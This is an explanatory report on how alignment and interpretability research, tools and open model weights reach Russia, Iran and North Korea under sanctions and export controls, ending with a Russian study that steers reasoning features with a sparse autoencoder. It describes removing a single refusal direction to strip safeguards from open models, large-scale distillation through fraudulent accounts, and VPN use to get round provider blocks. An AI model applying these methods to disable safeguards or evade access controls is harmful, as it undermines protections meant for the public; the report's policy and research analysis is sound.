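# How alignment and interpretability research reaches Russia, Iran and North Korea

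## Alignment and interpretability research, and the states cut off from it

Alignment research studies how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Interpretability research investigates which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. Much of this work is American. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that researchers in the United States working without foreign co-authors write a significant majority of AI safety papers, and that their most frequent foreign partners since 2017 have been Chinese.

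Russia, Iran and North Korea are outside most of that exchange. Their developers have still learned much of what they know from work published elsewhere, especially on capability methods, the techniques that make models perform better at tasks. These include architectures, training recipes and ways of preparing data. It is less clear whether alignment and interpretability research reaches them as readily.

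### Why followers might or might not matter

There is a respectable case that a state several years behind in AI can neglect alignment at little risk to anyone else. On this view, a misaligned system, one that pursues something its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe only if it were very capable, and very capable systems come from a few companies with enormous budgets. *Don't Just Aim for Frontier Labs*, a forum essay on where safety specialists should work, describes the underlying intuition that the danger comes from frontier models, which only a handful of laboratories build, but questions the career advice that people draw from it.

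Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply a simple model that puts the intuition on firmer ground. They treat a model's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ that its developer spends on computing power for training:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ turns dollars into computing operations and $f_a$ turns operations into performance. Cheaper chips raise $f_h$ and better algorithms raise $f_a$, so each year the same money buys a better model (the performance effect) and a given level of performance costs less (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

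Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes some threshold. The biggest spender crosses it first, then a developer with a middling budget, and eventually an individual can too. By then the biggest spender is well beyond it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". That qualification is as important as the conclusion, because in this model others eventually gain the same capability.

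A sanctioned state plainly does not get the same efficiency gains as everyone else, contrary to the simplest version of the model. Export controls hold $f_h$ down by making advanced chips scarcer and more expensive there, but they do little to $f_a$ as long as researchers publish their algorithms. Leading companies now publish fewer of them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. However, a developer can also avoid the cost of training by downloading a finished model. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

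The opposing argument starts from the danger of this catching up. BlueDot Impact's *Global Vulnerability*, an introductory essay on AI governance, says that somebody will probably know how to build powerful AI for a while before anybody knows how to build it safely, and that many others will gain the same ability soon after the first. In such a period, one careless actor might be enough to cause a catastrophe. As evidence of rapid spread, the essay cites GPT-3. Researchers at Huawei had a language model of comparable size about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and half a year later roughly six developers did, including some in South Korea and Israel. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which counts "rogue states" among the possible recipients, adds that every further developer at the frontier makes a coordinated pause harder. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*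 (2025) calls the delay between capabilities and safety measures "adaptation lag", and argues that slower proliferation would give more time to establish safety practices.

These works say little about how safety knowledge spreads. BlueDot's interval of danger would exist even if all knowledge flowed freely, because it comes before anyone has solved the problem. Once a solution exists somewhere, the argument also requires that followers copy the capability methods but miss the safety work. Writers tend to assume this, but it is an empirical question. Pilz and colleagues also note that leaders might use their stronger models to defend everyone against weaker ones, which would limit the damage done by late and careless developers. They doubt this would work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be far easier than defence.

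Policy also depends on whether alignment research already reaches these states. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and because the early devices were simple enough to describe without compromising weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the same parallel for AI, but warns that technical help on safety may also advance a rival's capabilities, so risk management protocols or incident reporting could be safer subjects. Policymakers have to decide whether sharing alignment research is worth that risk only if it does not already reach everyone unaided, since otherwise there is little left to share.

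### The technical terms

A language model is a large network of simple units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between those units. Training adjusts the weights step by step. Anyone can download, inspect and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model, an outsider can normally only send in text and receive text back, which is enough for testing behaviour but not for most interpretability work.

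Fine-tuning on human feedback shapes how a model answers after it has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the first to give answers that the second rates highly. This is an alignment method because it moves the model towards what people want. It also improves the model's performance, which makes it a technique with what Bucknall and colleagues call "capability externalities". A company with no interest in safety will adopt it to make a chatbot worth paying for. Finding it in a Russian or Iranian model is therefore weak evidence that alignment research as such has reached those countries. Finding alignment work that lacks this commercial benefit would be better evidence.

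Interpretability mostly falls in the second category. While a model processes a word, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, $x$, and a single number in that list usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

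Each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature in the model's activity, $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes the right-hand side to match $x$ while keeping nearly all the $z_j$ at zero. People can understand many of the resulting features. One might be active on passages about bridges, in Russian as well as in English, and stay at zero on almost everything else. A researcher would work out its meaning by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

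Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs, so that $x$ becomes $x + \alpha d_j$. A large positive $\alpha$ on the bridge feature would make the model bring up bridges even when the user asked about dinner, while a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the subject. Steering also works, with varying reliability, on features for traits developers care about more, such as deception or refusal.

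### What a research group needs

A research group that can read about SAEs can't necessarily train one, because research capacity has several parts and isolation affects them unevenly. Papers are the easiest part to get, followed by the software that records a model's internal activity, alters it and trains SAEs on it. The group also needs models to study, which in practice means open-weight models unless it has trained its own.

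It also needs computing power, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Much interpretability work involves running finished models, often small ones, and examining their internals. A shortage of chips should therefore hurt a group that trains large models more than one that studies small ones, although SAEs for a large model can be expensive to train.

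That leaves trained people and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people never fully write down and learn by working with those who have it. Pilz and colleagues note that since leading companies stopped describing their methods, efficiency improvements have spread mainly through employees who change companies. A laboratory in Pyongyang has almost no access to this channel.

### How sanctions differ

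"Sanctions" covers several instruments that bind different people and restrict different things. US persons may generally not deal with anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list). According to Orlova's *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (2026), the Treasury sanctioned two of Russia's main technical universities, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, in August 2022. Orlova, a science journalist who runs the T-invariant media project for Russian academics, writes that this made any cooperation with them illegal for US citizens, and that when an organisation is on a sanctions list, publishing with its authors is prohibited. The claim about publishing is too broad to describe every Western list. Even for the SDN list, the boundary between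 dealing with an institution and exchanging ideas with its staff is not always clear, as a sanctions rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has shown.

Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods and technology to an organisation on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, but being on the list does not make the organisation an SDN. The licence requirement affects shipments of things like advanced chips more than contact between researchers.

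The European Union restricted Russian science mainly by cutting funding and formal partnerships. Orlova reports that in March 2022 the European Commission stopped new contracts with Russian organisations under Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and froze payments under its predecessor. A month later the EU banned support for Russian state-owned bodies, which ended their part in existing projects.

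United Nations sanctions bind every member state, including China. Russia faces none because it can veto them in the Security Council. A 2016 resolution on North Korea requires members to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people who represent the state or are sponsored by it, except for medical exchanges and some work cleared case by case. The Council's earlier sanctions on Iran took effect again in September 2025, though Russia and China reject their validity.

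Much of the break with Russia was voluntary. Orlova counts about 15 large academic publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, that announced at the end of March 2022 that they would suspend sales to Russian and Belarusian research organisations. Freie Universität Berlin and TU Berlin cut their ties, and Skoltech alone received 22 notices from Western partners ending their contracts. Researchers may also become cautious about institutions that aren't on sanctions lists. Bucknall and colleagues note that universities may ask researchers to check their collaborators against these lists, and a busy academic may find it easier to drop the collaboration.

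The Russian government has added its own barriers. A June 2025 law requires approval from the FSB, the domestic security service, before foreigners can take part in certain kinds of research. The government has also declared at least 18 Western universities, alliances and programmes "undesirable", including Stanford and Berkeley. According to Orlova, Russians who share these organisations' links or content risk a fine. Stanford and Berkeley publish a great deal of AI research, so sharing even a freely available paper could be risky.

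Russia is the least isolated of the three states. It has close Chinese partners, and its developers build some of their models on Chinese ones. But by April 2026 at least one Western list included 55 of its research and educational organisations, and it has lost an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 scientists. Iran has been under broad American restrictions for decades, though its universities and companies still take part in some international technical work. North Korea is by far the most closed. The UN limits scientific cooperation with it, and its government keeps nearly all its citizens off the global internet.

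### Availability, ability and use

Safety research can "reach" a country in at least three senses: availability (people there can obtain it), ability (local researchers can work with it), and use (developers apply it to the models they release). Ability depends on the country's overall research capacity. A paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be easy to download in Tehran even if no group there has the practice to train a good one. Or a university group might train excellent SAEs and publish on them while the company behind the country's main chatbot ignores the work. Evidence of reach in one sense is therefore weak evidence of reach in the next, and download or citation counts don't show whether developers apply the research to released models.

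Researchers post alignment papers, SAE code and new training recipes in the same public places, so a reader who can open one can open the others. This implies that safety work spreads as well as capability methods do, though it is hard to find anyone who defends that view in print for Russia, Iran or North Korea. Public posting is a good argument that the work is available in these countries, a weaker one that people there are able to use it, and a still weaker one that they do.

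A more pessimistic answer is that safety work spreads less well. The clearest named proponent of a similar view is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic says the requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use, and that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic is an interested party, as a victim of the copying and a supporter of export controls. The safeguards are also mainly against misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and don't address whether a model pursues what its developer intends. Still, the mechanism is plausible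 well beyond China, because those who copy a model can choose what to copy.

Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. A developer answerable to an authoritarian government badly wants control over what its model says, and control over a model's behaviour is a large part of what alignment research offers. Demand for some of this work could therefore be strong in states that one might expect to be indifferent to it. However, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(Doom)*, a forum post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, claims that cautious laboratories adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones. The post compares frontier companies, but if its claim holds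 more widely, some developers would use less safety research than others even if all of them had full access to it.

The remaining answer is that the difference hardly matters, because these states are too far behind for their models' alignment to have much effect. The literature mostly implies this. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls projects such as GigaChat, the model family of the state-owned bank Sber, niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. He blames weak property rights and the concentration of power, and sees the same pattern in Iran, where a technology boom in the 2010s ended once members of the elite had seized the successful companies. Kiselev is an economist writing about growth and does not discuss misalignment. His evidence supports the claim that Russia will not lead, but it does not show that nothing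 dangerous can come from a country that does not lead. A developer with no prospect of training a frontier model can still download one less than a year old and modify it.

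## Papers, code and model weights under sanctions

US law lets researchers in Moscow and Tehran obtain most of what they need for interpretability work, because sanctions and export controls don't cover published material. Many of the practical obstacles arise because companies don't always offer everything the law allows.

### Sanctions law and export law

American sanctions on Russia, Iran and North Korea rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block trade and payments. The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format and whether or not anyone pays for them. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption*, a law firm's guide to how the provision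 affects imports, reproduces the examples Congress gave, which include publications, films, microfiche, compact disks and news wire feeds. The list is older than most of the web, but it isn't exhaustive and the exemption applies regardless of format, so it probably covers a PDF as well as a printed article.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, applies the exemption only to works that already exist in full. An American who helps a sanctioned institution finish a manuscript may therefore be providing a service, which is how peer review came into question. OFAC also excludes some export-controlled material. Its definition varies little between sanctions programmes. The Nicaragua version, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials*, excludes items controlled under a 1979 export statute. Congress has since replaced that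 statute, so the exact limits of the exemption are open to some argument. For research code, at least, exemption from sanctions depends partly on export law.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of that law through the Export Administration Regulations. Under *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR, as of August 2026), unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to these regulations once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, as is handing it out freely at a conference open to the interested public. The definition also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to reviewers or conference organisers, provided the author intends it to be made public if accepted. Files for making guns on computer-controlled machines and certain encryption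 software remain controlled even after publication, but neither exception affects something like a sparse autoencoder.

Unpublished research can also fall outside the regulations. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research here means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. As far as export controls go, a university group can therefore safely discuss half-finished results with a Russian colleague. A company that has decided to keep its alignment methods secret can't rely on this rule and needs to check whether it may pass them on at all.

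Sanctions apply to research in the same way whatever its subject. A paper on detecting deception in a model gets the same legal treatment as a paper on training a model at lower cost.

Model weights fit these categories less neatly than papers do, but weights that a developer posts for anyone to download look very much like published technology or software. The government came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The law firm King & Spalding explained that the control did not cover open-weight models or closed models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the framework and removed the control on weights.

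The legal status of open weights is uncertain. Some developers attach conditions to passing their models on, and a strict reader could say that such a model is not available "without restrictions". Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also points out that it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A future government might therefore be able to require licences for releasing them. Such a rule could not recall copies already downloaded in Russia, however, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

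These exemptions protect sharing information much more than they protect dealing directly with the people who receive it. An American may post a paper publicly, and a researcher at Skoltech, which is on the SDN list, can read it. The same American needs a licence to train Skoltech's staff or write custom software for the institute. Much of the useful contact in open-source work falls between these cases, and cautious people have little reason under the law to find out exactly where the line is. Answering a bug report on a public page is close to publishing, while a long private exchange about someone's failing training run looks more like a service.

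### Which services work from Russia and Iran

The main services that a researcher would want are open to roughly this extent:

| Service | Russia | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (papers) | Open to readers | Open to readers |
| GitHub (code) | Open, except to SDNs | Open under a US licence, except to SDNs and some officials |
| GitHub Copilot (AI coding assistant) | Closed | Closed |
| Hugging Face (model weights) | Open in practice | Open in practice |
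| Google Colab (borrowed processors) | Free version usable, paid version hard to buy | Undependable |
| Closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Not offered | Not offered |

The table has no column for North Korea because GitHub and the closed-model companies exclude the country, and its government's closed network keeps nearly everyone there from reaching the other resources listed.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most researchers share their code, has the best-documented history of restricting and restoring access. In July 2019 it blocked users in Iran because of US trade restrictions, as The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021) recounts. The block ended on 5 January 2021, when GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that the US government had licensed the company to offer Iranian developers all its services, private and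 public, free and paid. That licence covered only GitHub, but in 2022, during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, the Treasury issued General License D-2, a broader standing permission to provide internet services to Iranians. GitHub welcomed it, saying it would "open the door for other platforms". The licence doesn't oblige any company to serve Iran, though, and one that expects little revenue there may well decide that the legal work isn't worth it.

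GitHub's terms as of July 2026 list Crimea, the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, Cuba, Iran and North Korea as under US sanctions. Russia itself is not listed, so most Russian developers can use the site much as developers in unsanctioned countries do. An Iranian university can open an organisation account and use it to work with its students. GitHub infers users' locations from their IP addresses and payment history, and it doesn't flag people by nationality or ethnicity. An Iranian doctoral student in Toronto should therefore have no trouble, but someone visiting Crimea may lose part of the service until they leave.

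GitHub may restrict Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) wherever they are, and its terms forbid anyone from using the site on their behalf. A student at Skoltech or the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology can presumably keep a personal repository, but running one for the institute might break the terms. GitHub also bars the export of Copilot, its AI assistant, to Russia, Iran and North Korea. An Iranian programmer can therefore download the code for an interpretability experiment but can't use Copilot to adapt it, at least not openly.

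Hugging Face is the main site for sharing model weights. Sber has posted GigaChat models there despite being an SDN, and researchers at the University of Tehran have posted a Persian language model, so the site is evidently accessible from Russia and Iran. Most downloads need no account. Some developers make users log in and accept terms first, as Meta has with Llama and Google with earlier versions of Gemma, and can reject applicants. These requirements are a weak barrier because other people often repost the files and Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope carry many of the same models.

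Google Colab lets people run code on Google's processors from a web browser, which matters most to students without a suitable computer. The free version needs only a Google account, but better processors require payment with a card that works internationally. Russian Visa and Mastercard cards stopped working abroad when both companies suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. Iranian cards don't work abroad either, and GitHub warns Iranian customers that payment processors may refuse them even though its licence covers paid services. Google has long blocked Iranian IP addresses from its cloud platform, so students in Iran can't count on Colab.

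OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't list Russia, Iran or North Korea among the countries where they offer their models. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned from unsupported countries. Many individuals get round these blocks with VPNs or resellers, but it is risky to build a research project on an account that the provider may close at any time. A provider may also have to cut off all its users. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. It is unclear whether letting somebody use a hosted model counts as exporting it, but the episode shows that users of a closed model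 can lose access much more easily than users of a downloaded one.

Interpretability research can tolerate losing access to closed models, because outsiders can't see inside them anyway. The loss does make labelling features harder. A large SAE has far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a strong language model read the passages that activate each feature and propose a description. A Russian group can use a Chinese open-weight model for this, though the descriptions will probably be worse. Behavioural tests suffer more, because researchers can't compare a local model with Claude or GPT without access to them.

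The remaining requirement is computing power. Groups that couldn't import advanced chips could often rent them in a third country, and BIS's earlier guidance was that supplying computing capacity alone did not count as an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule of November 2026 makes a large exception by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, includes Russia, Iran and North Korea among these countries and puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 processors. Renting through a middleman may not avoid the rule, which also covers customers that train or supply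 models for companies in those countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A group that studies a model of a few billion parameters needs one or perhaps a few such processors, so the new rule hardly affects it. Other law still applies below the threshold. For example, an American company can't rent even a single processor to an SDN without permission.

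### The open safety tools

The software for alignment and interpretability research is mostly free, and some of it would have been very expensive to make locally.

Many people start with TransformerLens, a Python library that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda created. It loads an open-weight model, records the model's internal activity at every layer as it processes a text, and lets the researcher change that activity partway through. Suppose a model correctly completes a sentence about Paris with "France". The researcher can replace Paris with Rome, run the model again, copy one layer's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes from "Italy" to "France". If it does, that layer carries information about the city. The library's MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

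Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a collection of more than 400 SAEs. They cover every layer of two small versions of its open-weight model Gemma 2 and some layers of a larger one. A researcher who downloads them can look for features and steer the model with them without first training SAEs. DeepMind estimated that making the collection took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Few university groups anywhere could obtain that much, let alone one under sanctions. DeepMind released its successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

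The second collection also contains many transcoders. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few readable features, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activity at a single point. This lets researchers follow a computation from layer to layer. Both collections are under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution. The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models have stricter terms, which prohibit some uses and allow Google to restrict users who break them. In practice, Google can do little about a model that someone runs offline.

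Neuronpedia is a website where people can browse features like these without installing anything. It shows the passages that most activate each feature, along with a proposed description, and lets visitors steer some models. Its makers released the code under the MIT licence in 2025, so a group that lost access to the site, or didn't want its searches to pass through a foreign server, could host its own copy.

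In May 2025 Anthropic, with outside collaborators, released a library for circuit tracing, which uses transcoders to work out how a model reached a particular answer. The library computes how much each active feature contributed to each later one. If $z_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$ on the text in question, then the contribution is

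$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The library removes the weak contributions and draws the rest as a graph. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might run from features for Dallas to a feature for Texas, then to one that promotes the answer Austin. The researcher checks the graph by suppressing the Texas feature to see whether Austin disappears. This check is necessary because transcoders only approximate the model, and a graph can look convincing while missing part of the model's computation. This library also has an MIT licence and works on small versions of Gemma and Llama.

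Anthropic's auditing tool Petri (2025) tests a model's behaviour without examining its internals. A researcher describes a worry in ordinary language, such as that a model will hide its mistakes from its employer. One language model, the auditor, invents a situation to test this and plays the other people in it, faking the results of any software the tested model tries to use. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour. The code is also under the MIT licence, but Anthropic designed Petri with Claude in mind as the auditor and judge. A user in Moscow would have to substitute models available there, and a weaker auditor will probably miss more.

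Petri runs on Inspect, a framework for testing models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2024, also under the MIT licence. An Inspect test has a set of problems, a procedure for having the model attempt them and a method of scoring the results. The procedure can give the model tools inside a sealed-off environment. Since Inspect can test a model on the user's own machine, a Russian or Iranian developer could, without telling anyone, run many of the public safety tests that British officials use.

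None of these licences excludes a country, but they don't override sanctions law. Together the tools give a small group most of what it needs to study a small open-weight model, and at least one Russian team has combined several of them. They are less useful to a developer that wants to study its own model. Gemma Scope's SAEs describe Gemma and would be meaningless if attached to GigaChat. Sber would have to train new ones, which requires people who have done it before and a lot of computing power.

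### Why the loss of journals mattered less

Russian scientists lost most of their official access to scientific literature and databases in 2022. Orlova cites a Russian Academy of Sciences estimate that the country no longer has access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based scientific output. Clarivate disconnected Russian institutions from its citation database, Web of Science, in May 2022. At about the same time, Elsevier ended their access to Scopus, a similar database, and to Reaxys, which chemists use to look up compounds and reactions.

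The 97.5% figure applies only to paid institutional access. It excludes free articles and those that scientists get from colleagues abroad or from pirate libraries such as Sci-Hub. Orlova also reports that Chinese partners give Russian researchers access to international databases.

Machine learning research hardly depends on journal subscriptions. Its leading conferences, including NeurIPS, put accepted papers online for free, and authors commonly post them on arXiv months earlier. Alignment research relies on journals even less. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own websites, and much of the field's debate takes place on public forums. A chemist who loses access to Reaxys loses a tool that is difficult to replace, but an interpretability researcher whose university can no longer pay Elsevier may see little immediate effect.

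The resilience of AI research fits Orlova's broader finding that the natural and exact sciences came through the break with the West far better than the social sciences and humanities, though she doesn't single out machine learning. She attributes the difference to state priority and cooperation with China, and doesn't mention free access to papers. AI has benefited from all three, so it is hard to say how much of its resilience is due to open publication alone. Free access also doesn't help with the parts of research that depend on people meeting.

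### Capability methods and the weights that carry them

Capability methods spread through the same sites as alignment research, but they also spread through downloadable models. Such a model contains the results of its makers' choices about architecture, data and training, and a developer can benefit from those choices without understanding them. The developer can fine-tune the model on Persian text and release it, or use its answers to train a smaller one. Interpretability has no equivalent shortcut, because a researcher who downloads the weights has everything they would study but still has to analyze it.

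How much capability arrives this way depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. On the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. The institute's October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap has not obviously been closing.

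Other measurements give somewhat longer delays. For hacking skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones from 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models?* gave the least favourable figures for open models, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private results deserve some weight. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Four months is probably somewhat optimistic as a general figure, but all these estimates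 are under a year.

Isolated developers will often be further behind than that, since the strongest open models are too large for ordinary hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of a year or less earlier, so a developer in Iran with a gaming computer can still get fairly close to the state of the art. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so an American decision to stop publishing weights would not cut off the supply.

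Downloaded weights include some safety work, because most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests before releasing them. Whoever downloads a model can undo this, often by fine-tuning it on a modest number of examples. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues demonstrated a method that needs no further training. They compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, found a single direction in each model's activity that governed refusal, and removed it, after which the models mostly complied with harmful requests. Hobbyists soon turned the method into simple scripts, and Hugging Face now hosts many models modified this way. Among people who modify open models, the method is probably the most widely used product of interpretability research, and they use it mainly to remove safeguards.

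## Interpretability research in Russia and what it is built from

At least two groups in Moscow publish interpretability research at the same conferences as American and Chinese laboratories. One works mainly at AIRI, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and the other at T-Tech, the technology arm of the online bank T-Bank. Both can train SAEs and steer models with them. They also state in their papers what they borrowed, so readers can work out how much of this ability depends on material from abroad and roughly how much computing power it takes.

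### A study of reasoning features

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out pages of working before they answer. This working is full of words like "perhaps" and "alternatively", often where a step comes into question or a new approach begins. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for features inside a model that produce this behaviour. The seven authors work at AIRI, Skoltech, HSE University, the communications university MTUCI, Sber's AI division, and a centre for trusted AI at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Ivannikov Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS). Russia's Ministry of Economic Development supported the work with a grant, and the paper appeared at AAAI 2026, a leading AI conference.

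The group studied a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and trained an SAE on its activity at layer 19. For each token (a word or piece of a word), that activity is a list of 4,096 numbers, $x$. The SAE has a dictionary of 65,536 features, and training it means minimising

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are again the strength and direction of feature $j$. The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the sum penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The sum multiplies each strength by the length of $d_j$ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every $z_j$ tiny and every $d_j$ correspondingly long, without making the description any simpler.

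The finished SAE used an average of about 85 features per token and explained 84.2% of the variance in the model's activity. An earlier version of the paper, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), gave 68.5% for an SAE with the same settings and reported identical steering results. The group may have changed how it measured explained variance, so it is safer not to rely much on either number.

To find the features connected with reasoning, the group first needed a list of reasoning words. It compared DeepSeek-R1's working on a collection of problems with formal solutions to the same problems, and looked for words that were much more frequent in the working. After removing words that are common in books generally, the researchers chose ten by hand. They then gave each feature $i$ a score:

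$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i,R)}{\sum_j \mu(j,R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i,N)}{\sum_j \mu(j,N)}$$

$R$ is the set of tokens from two before to three after any of the ten reasoning words, and $N$ is all the other tokens. $\mu(i,R)$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over the tokens in $R$. Each fraction is therefore the feature's share of all feature activity, one for $R$ and the other for $N$. A feature with the same share in both sets scores zero or less.

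The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the proportion of that activity near word $r$. $H_i$ is 1 for a feature that is equally active near all ten words and 0 for one that is active near only one of them. A feature that does nothing but detect "wait" therefore can't get a positive score. The group set $\alpha$ to 0.7, which softens the adjustment. For a feature that is equally active near two words and inactive near the rest, it multiplies the first fraction by about 0.43.

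The researchers read passages that activated each of the top 200 features by this score (0.3% of the total) and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps. They could not confidently classify the others. They also steered the model with each of the 46 at various strengths and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe the effect on the model's writing. Only five received a mixed description that fitted no clear group.

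The main test was whether steering improved the model's answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or slightly lowered it, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. The group took the best nine, plus one that made the working shorter, and tried them on two more tests: AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model answered every question four times and the most common answer counted. Some of the results were:

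| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average working on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 tokens |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 tokens |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 tokens |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 tokens |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 tokens |

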